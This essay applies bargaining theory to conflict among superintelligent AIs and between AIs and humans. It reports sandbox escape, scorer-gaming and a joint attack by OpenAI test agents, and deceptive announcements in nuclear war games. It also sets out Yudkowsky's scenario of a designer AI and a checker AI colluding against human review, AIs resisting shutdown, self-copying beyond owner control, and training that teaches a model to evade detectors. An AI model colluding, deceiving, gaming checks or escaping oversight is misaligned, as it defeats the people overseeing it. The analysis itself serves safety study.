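A superintelligence might run as millions of copies. If every copy cares only about one shared aim, the loss of a copy matters only as far as it sets back that aim, and whichever copy decides on war will take all the losses into account. Such an AI would fit the assumption of a single actor better than any state does. But if each copy cares about its own task, or about continuing to run, the copies that plan a war could stay on safe computers while other copies lose theirs.

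An AI that acts for a company might count the company's losses and ignore the harm to everyone else. An AI that acts for a government adds a second decision-maker alongside the leader, and their biases multiply. Suppose a leader bears half of A's losses in the example above, and the leader's AI gives those losses half the weight that the leader does. The AI then counts only a quarter of A's losses, so war is worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 to it. B will concede no more than 10, so they fight, although a concession of 5 would have satisfied the leader.

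Bias can also make a decision-maker too cautious. Jackson and Morelli give the example of a democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat. An AI that expected its owner to replace it if it failed might be reluctant to fight for the same reason.

An owner who discovers that its AI is biased towards war may not want to correct the bias. In the example, if A picks a decider with a bias of 3 and B picks an unbiased one, B pays A 10 and there is no war. If both pick deciders with a bias of 3, they fight, and each country loses 10 on average. Jackson and Morelli conclude that ordinary citizens can benefit from a leader more warlike than themselves, as long as the other side's leader is not.

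The danger grows when the two sides choose their deciders before they know the stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the loser will have to give up 60 instead of 40. If A's decider has a bias of 2, B can always offer enough to keep the peace, and A expects to receive 5.5. With a bias of 3, A receives 10 if the stakes are low and fights if they are high, for an average of 8. A therefore picks the decider with a bias of 3 and accepts a 10% chance of war. Developers of AI negotiators would face the same temptation. B makes these transfers because it knows how A's decider will behave, so transparency could make a biased AI advantageous to its side, as it can a spiteful one.

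### Owners who keep their AIs closed

The idea that superintelligences would inspect each other also assumes that they are free to let others inspect them. In an online discussion about whether AIs could join forces against people, one participant objected that most arguments for AIs' special ability to coordinate rely on reading each other's source code or merging their goals. The participant found it unclear why AIs with different owners would be so transparent to each other. A company has good reasons to guard its AI's weights, since a rival that had them could run the model and search it for weaknesses. The participant also expected companies to use every available tool to read and control their own AIs. On this view, an AI's owner could read it much more easily than a rival AI could, and companies and states would remain important actors.

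An owner and its AI may disagree about whether to allow inspection. In the even-odds case, an even split is worth 0.1 more to each side than war. If letting B inspect the AI would cost A's owner 0.15 in lost business, the owner would rather fight than settle on those terms. An AI that ignores the lost business would rather allow inspection and settle than fight. Like the deciders above, this AI is sheltered from a cost, but here it is a cost of making peace.

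An AI might therefore reveal itself without permission. The same participant replied that any method that lets AIs trust each other should also help people oversee them. For instance, if the AIs emailed each other, a person could pretend to be one and ask about their plans. Others thought an AI much more capable than the tools for reading it could evade them, though one person pointed out that people would use increasingly capable AIs to improve the tools. Owners might also agree to some disclosure. If each AI wrote a separate program to negotiate for it, as in the arena proposed after the Hotz debate, its owner would not have to hand over the weights.

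AIs have already got round barriers that their owner put between them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 of them, which it had meant to isolate, found a way to share a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account by outside evaluators, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. But this is weak evidence of how rivals would bargain. The agents shared an objective, and one agent's passing score took nothing away from another, so they had no prize to divide.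 About 95% of them ran on a single internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an OpenAI researcher noted that some of their training had involved collaborating with other agents. METR adds that its investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts and probably missed some errors.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have had AIs play against each other to see how they behave when their aims conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

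Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once, each choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it.

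At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its choices of a more limited nuclear attack and a final warning. After nuclear threats or strikes, the opponent moved to a less aggressive action only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

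The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude was usually truthful when the stakes were low, but once the fighting became more serious, it mostly acted more aggressively than it had announced. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one of the games with a deadline, it had often acted less aggressively than it threatened to. Gemini expected it to use only conventional forces on what turned out to be the last turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a wide nuclear attack. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught the model a restraint that it abandoned when it faced certain defeat, but he could not confirm this from outside the company.

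Such an abrupt change makes it harder to treat a model as an actor with fixed aims that a rival could learn by watching it. Opponents judged GPT-5.2 to be more credible than Gemini, but the predictions they based on its past restraint were wrong when they mattered most. Escalating at a deadline can still be rational, because a side that is about to lose everything has little to lose by gambling, unless it also cares about the destruction that escalation would cause.

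The games do not show whether the models cared about that, because Payne didn't specify what they should value. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but the rules didn't set how much those losses mattered compared with winning. Without costs of fighting, there is no way to calculate a bargaining range. The models also couldn't sign a binding agreement or divide the territory and stop. A side that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting would lose more ground and get nothing in return. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that it may come from the models' training or from a fear of looking weak, but the rules alone might explain much of it.

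In the experiment, the three games between copies of the same model come closest to a meeting between identical agents. Claude and its copy turned to nuclear threats or strikes by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. GPT-5.2 and its copy played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Payne argues that the Claude game shows how credibility can speed up a war, because each side believed the other's threats and escalated anyway. But each model played its copy only once, and the crises were different. Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one, while GPT-5.2's was about an alliance. The copies also could not read each other's private reasoning, so the games don't show what effect transparency would have had.

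Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. He also cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to arms control, where the two sides try to reach an agreement.

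### Language models that read each other's strategies

Other experiments give the models the transparency that the crisis games lacked. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write the kind of programs that program equilibrium requires.

The researchers first took 239 programs that people had written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to read each program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. As a group, the models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

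Suppose A is equally likely to face a cooperative or a treacherous program and judges either kind correctly 84% of the time. If A judges a program cooperative, it can be 84% sure. That is well above the 60% A needs in the first-strike example, but below the 94% it would need if the prize were ten times as valuable. The test was also easier than a real inspection. The programs were short, their authors had written them to win a game rather than to mislead a reader, and a program that cooperates with a harmless partner might still exploit a different one.

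Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents, both running on the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after each match they could read each other's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and a third group to deceive where it would help.

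The deceptive agents attempted exploitation more often than the others, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader. Even so, they did not do much better than their opponents. Agents of every kind scored best against cooperative ones, but took only moderate advantage of them.

The researchers then calculated which kind of agent would spread if the more successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score replaced all the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over. Readable programs therefore allowed cooperation but did not ensure it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not end up cooperating.

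The agents' programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which work without reading the opponent's code. But these strategies work only in repeated games, so they would not help the gunslingers.

Both agents ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how AIs from different developers would fare. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that the model may have learnt these strategies from its training data, and that real agents would rarely see as much of each other's code. Even in this experiment, each agent saw its opponent's programs but not the plain-English description of strategy that the opponent wrote before each one.

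## Why humans might be left out of the bargain

Some writers on AI risk expect superintelligences to leave humans with nothing, even if the AIs can settle with one another. These writers give two reasons that are easily confused: humans and AIs could not verify each other's promises, and humans would be too weak to be worth making concessions to.

### The argument

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different aims. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humans, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join agreements that depend on reading it.

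He adds that people could not protect themselves by setting such AIs against each other. In his example, people ask one AI to design machines on the scale of molecules and another to check the designs. Unknown to them, the designer wants only staples and the checker wants only paperclips. The scheme fails as follows:

1. The designer produces a design that would let it defeat humans.
2. It binds itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants.
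3. The checker verifies that the designer is bound, which a human-level mind could not do.
4. The checker approves the design, and the two AIs divide the universe.

In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but people cannot.

Suppose the checker thinks the plot has a 60% chance of success and expects nothing if it fails. Approving the design is then worth 0.3 of the universe to it. To outbid the designer, people would have to promise more than that, and the checker would have to believe them. The checker also has to consider whether people planted the designer's offer as a test. Working code for a superintelligence would be good evidence that they had not, since they could not have written it themselves. This requires AIs that can verify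 each other far better than anyone can verify an AI today.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the idea that a society of AIs would need property rights, which would then protect humans too. They argue that such a society might never exist, since one AI could get far enough ahead to control the world, or several could merge. If it did exist, two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without assigning anything to humans, who could not put up much of a fight. Other AIs would not see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as farmers don't see each other as thieves for taking eggs from their hens.

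Opacity might also leave humans out of the bargain. Two AIs might be able to verify each other's honesty or jointly build a third AI that both trust. If an AI offered to build one with humans, the humans would probably lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to recognise one that would cheat them.

### How much weakness explains

To apply the bargaining model, let A be the AIs acting together and B be humanity. The AIs will accept no less than p − cA, so the most that humans can get is

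(1 − p) + cA,

which is the humans' own chance of winning plus what the war would cost the AIs.

| AIs' chance of winning | AIs' cost of war | Most that humans can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the AIs would win a war with probability 0.99 and suffer damage worth only 0.01 of the prize, humans can get at most 0.02 of the prize, even if both sides can read each other perfectly and every promise is binding. They may well get less. If the damage to humans would exceed 0.01 of the prize, war is worth less than nothing to them, so they would do better to accept any offer than to fight.

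Humans who were just as opaque but had an even chance of winning would be much better off. They would run some risk of war with the AIs, as governments that cannot read each other do, but they could hope for about half of the prize. Against AIs that are nearly sure to win with few losses, humans can lose no more through opacity than the 0.02 they might otherwise have had.

Humans would be in an even weaker position if the war went as Yudkowsky expects. He expects a hostile AI to hide its aims until it is almost certain to win and can kill everyone at the same moment. In the model, p would then be close to 1 and cA close to 0, so humans would get almost nothing even if they could read code perfectly.

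A small share could still be a large amount. If the prize were ten times as valuable and war did the same damage, the largest share humans could get would fall from 0.02 to 0.011, but it would be worth more than five times as much. People might live very well on 1% of the resources that superintelligences could reach. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the AIs would not need to offer that much.

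Humans could also get a share through an AI that acts for them. If one of Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences acted for humanity, and the 20 were equally strong and divided the prize evenly, humans would get 5%. The other AIs could read that AI's code, so it would not matter to them that humans are opaque. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore assumes that nobody has built such an AI. Much of his list explains why he thinks people are not on course to do so.

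### When AIs compete for human help

Humans who could not win a war themselves might still affect who wins one between AIs. Suppose A and B are now two evenly matched superintelligences, and war costs each 0.1. Humans control chip factories and power stations, and their help would raise either AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6.

If humans help A, the bargaining range for A's share moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.7. If the AIs settle in the middle, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A would offer humans as much as 0.1 for their help if they would otherwise stay neutral. If they would otherwise help B, A's share without a deal would be 0.4, so A would offer as much as 0.2.

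| | A gets | B gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI buys human help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only A makes an offer, and pays 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| A and B bid as high as they can | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Humans could get as much as 0.2 of the prize by selling their help, even if they couldn't defeat either AI. But A and B would both do better if they agreed not to buy it. Each would be tempted to break this agreement. For example, A would get 0.55 instead of 0.5 if it alone bought help for 0.05. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are similarly tempted to undercut each other, and such agreements are easier to keep if the companies can see each other's prices.

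A and B could keep the agreement if they could read each other's programs. Each could submit a program that refuses to buy human help if the other's program is identical, and bids for it otherwise. If A submitted anything else, the bidding would start and A would end up with about 0.4 instead of 0.5. Transparency between the AIs would then deprive humans of their share. But if A could secretly buy help through a copy of itself that B didn't know about, the agreement might collapse. Humans therefore have a better chance of selling their help when AIs are worse at verifying each other. They also do better when there are more AIs, because a single buyer is enough to spoil the agreement.

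Humans could threaten to toss a coin and help one AI for free if neither paid. The threat would not break up the agreement, because A and B would each still get 0.5 on average. They could also agree in advance to split the prize evenly whichever of them the humans helped.

A cannot read humans' minds to find out whether they mean to help. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that they will help it and a 25% chance that they will secretly help B, their promise is worth only 0.05 to A. If the chances are equal, the promise is worth nothing. But A can see whether a power station is supplying it with electricity, and it can pay on delivery. It would find it harder to trust humans with secrets or with sabotage behind B's lines.

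Humans also have to trust A. Once A has used their help to get a better deal from B, it no longer needs them, and they cannot check its program to see whether it will give them their share. Receiving the share in advance would help only if A could not take it back later. If A and B have permanently settled their differences, humans again face AIs that could defeat them with few losses, and can hold on to no more than 0.02. To keep their share, humans would need the AIs to remain rivals, or some human help to remain hard to replace.

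### Rivals who settle at someone else's expense

Powerful rivals have often avoided war with each other by dividing up something that belonged to a weaker party. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Prussia did not want to be drawn into a war between Austria and Russia. Prussia promoted a plan for all three to take land from Poland, and in 1772 they took nearly a third of Poland's territory. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, with no African government taking part.

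These cases support the prediction that strong rivals can settle at a weaker party's expense, but they do not support opacity as the reason. Austria could read Poland's intentions about as well as Russia's. European governments could evidently negotiate with many African and American peoples, since they signed treaties with them, but they broke many of those treaties once they were strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that until fairly recently people did not respect the property of other cultures. In all these cases the two sides were equally intelligent, and the weaker side still lost out.

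Rivalry has sometimes protected weaker parties. In 1896, Britain and France agreed to keep their forces out of central Siam, which lay between their colonies. Siam remained independent, though it lost outlying territory to both. Each empire preferred a neutral Siam to a border with the other. Two superintelligences with binding programs might not need such a buffer, because they could trust each other to respect a border.

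In eighteenth-century North America, Britain and France competed for alliances with Native nations through gifts and trade. After Britain defeated France in Canada, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on the gifts. Something similar happens to humans in the example above once A and B have settled, because neither still has a reason to reward humans for help against the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use animals as analogies. They note that people never recognised dodos as having property rights, and predict that a city whose laws gave mice all the big decisions and most of the property would soon be under human control. They think this prediction is safe even though nobody could say when the mice would lose power or what would replace them. But humans, unlike mice and dodos, can make offers, deliver goods and threaten others, so the analogies hold only if the gap in ability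 is so large that none of these would matter. AIs might create such a gap over time, but what humans can do still matters to an AI that depends on their power stations.

Some human owners also could not defend what they own. Infants inherit houses, and frail people keep their savings, because others enforce their claims. The enforcers usually care about the owners or rely on the same rules themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could rely on rules that protect only AIs, just as farmers respect each other's property but not that of hens.

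An AI might still want rules that protect the weak if it feared becoming weak itself. If B's chance of winning a war with A is about to fall, B will care how A treats parties that A can easily defeat, and may take A's treatment of humans as a guide. But if B can read A's program, it can find out directly how A will treat it. B could also ask A for a binding promise that covers only B, which would restrict A less than a promise to everyone weaker. Transparency would therefore weaken one reason AIs might have to treat humans well.

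### War between humans and AIs of similar power

Opacity is more dangerous when humans are strong enough to fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AIs that have conflicting aims and roughly the same power as humanity. Goldstein leaves out vastly stronger AIs because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows, and bargaining theory doesn't apply when the gap is like that between people and the ants whose hills they step on.

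In his model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes the rest. The bargaining range for A's share runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the AIs' chance of winning were 0.99 and war destroyed a fifth of the prize, humans could get up to about 0.21 of it. If war destroyed only a hundredth, they could get no more than 0.02. Even humans with almost no chance of winning could get a sizeable share if a war would do enough damage.

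Goldstein thinks three causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AIs of similar power. One is disagreement about who would win. AIs' test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and there has never been a similar war to learn from. Much of the fighting might be over computer networks, and biological or chemical weapons might have no effect on AIs. Uncertainty need not lead to disagreement, but humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who see AIs as mere tools may be sure of winning. If humans put their chance of winning at 100% and the AIs put theirs at 50%, no division can satisfy both unless their combined losses from war would equal at least half the value of the prize.

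Shifts in power could also prevent a bargain. AIs have tended to improve steadily as developers used more data and computing power, but new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up AI research. Goldstein considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because they leave less room for a bargain, and humans might attack to prevent such a jump. Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power, such as whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power a little. Fearon's later work suggests that small shifts need not lead to war, so humans might be able to allow improvements in small steps, if they could measure them.

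His remaining cause makes a war more destructive once it has begun. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited with the help of focal points, boundaries that stand out to both sides, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

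Goldstein treats this as a commitment problem, but neither side would gain by breaking a limit that the other was keeping, since it would get 0.3 instead of 0.4. The two sides instead lack a limit that each expects the other to recognise. AIs may have no civilians, cities or prisoners that humans could spare in return for being spared, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

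Some of his remedies would create such limits artificially. A published list could match each human city with a particular group of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, or humans could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also suggests making it harder for AIs to act together, for instance by building them with many different designs. In an example from Schelling, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences, however, can coordinate because they can read each other's code.

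### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving humans and AIs more to lose from a war with each other. Current law treats an AI as its owner's property, so a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose aims differ from the company's, which gives the AI a reason to resist. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disempower it permanently.

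| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 each | Humans get 0, AIs get 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans get 5,000, AIs get 0 | 1,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Humans could promise not to switch AIs off, but this would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off, and the AIs would expect humans to break the promise.

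Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each one gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. Peaceful trade becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, so each side still has to expect the other to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

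They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more deals. This is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each deal is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before it, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking. For trading to be worth more, that factor has to be above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a side that discounts the future by up to about 20% a year would keep trading, but with one deal a year, only an extremely patient side would. The plan therefore depends on how much the trade is worth each year compared with what either side could seize.

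Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities to show that trade promotes peace. Cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment in Israel, people who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These studies are encouraging about groups of people who still have things to sell each other, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that might one day need nothing from humans and be able to defeat them with little loss to itself.

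### Whether the gains would last

An AI that can do every job better than humans might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein explain this using comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by concentrating on the work where its time is relatively most valuable. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so it could spend all its computing power on mathematics.

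Whether an AI would keep trading with humans depends on what it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can pay them in something it has plenty of. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of it, and could maintain the servers with less than a person needs, would do better to do the work itself, take over the power supply and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan would then fail. It would also fail if AIs wanted only natural resources from humans, because trade would end once the AIs had them.

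Humans and AIs could go to war while trade was still worthwhile, just because they expected the gains to end. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation holds in their model only if the number of deals has no fixed limit. Suppose both sides knew that in ten years AIs would have no more use for human labour. The AIs would then have no reason not to attack after the last deal. Humans could foresee this and would want to attack just before, so the AIs would want to attack earlier still, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about when the gains will end helps prevent this.

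AIs could also use their earnings to buy weapons or improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein therefore want laws, backed by heavy penalties, that stop AIs from increasing their own abilities without human oversight. They argue that rights would make penalties possible, because an AI with no property and no future has nothing to lose. They expect rights to make little difference for AIs so weak that humans can easily control them. They conclude that cooperation is impossible, with or without rights, if AIs are so strong that they risk nothing by fighting humans and gain nothing by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the most powerful AIs, but think that AIs could become very powerful before reaching that point.

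They also suggest raising the cost of war to AIs. Humans could build a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. If the device had an even chance of working and would cost the AIs 0.2 of the prize, it would add 0.1 to cA. The most that humans could get in the 0.99 case would then rise from 0.02 to 0.12, even though they were no more likely to win. Losing advanced chips might not hurt people much, since most ordinary computing uses other chips. The AIs would have to know about the device to be deterred by it, but the more they knew, the more easily they could disable it.

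### While humans can read AIs

For now, humans can examine AIs much more closely than AIs can examine humans. Developers hold an AI's weights, keep logs of what it does and can run copies of it in invented situations. Salib and Goldstein want to preserve this advantage. They would deny AIs a general right to privacy, because privacy could hide new abilities and make it harder to estimate who would win a war. They also suggest the law might require AIs to record how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights.

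An AI has no comparable way to check a human promise. If humans offer to leave it running in return for its cooperation, it has to judge whether they, and whoever governs after them, will keep their word. Laws are a partial substitute for readable code, because an AI can read a statute and the record of how courts have applied it. Salib and Goldstein point out that legal change is slow and that courts and police enforce existing rules by default, but a legislature can still repeal a law.

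Humans might also be able to examine an AI and still not understand it, since developers already have trouble interpreting today's models. Yudkowsky warns that detectors of hostile thoughts could make AIs harder to understand if developers train an AI against them, because the training would partly reduce such thoughts and partly favor ones that the detectors miss.

A company that keeps its AI's weights secret from rivals protects its advantage in inspecting that AI, and makes it harder for AIs with different owners to inspect each other. The advantage would shrink if the AI copied itself to computers outside the company's control and kept changing there. The company would then have only an outdated version, while other AIs could still ask to inspect the current one.
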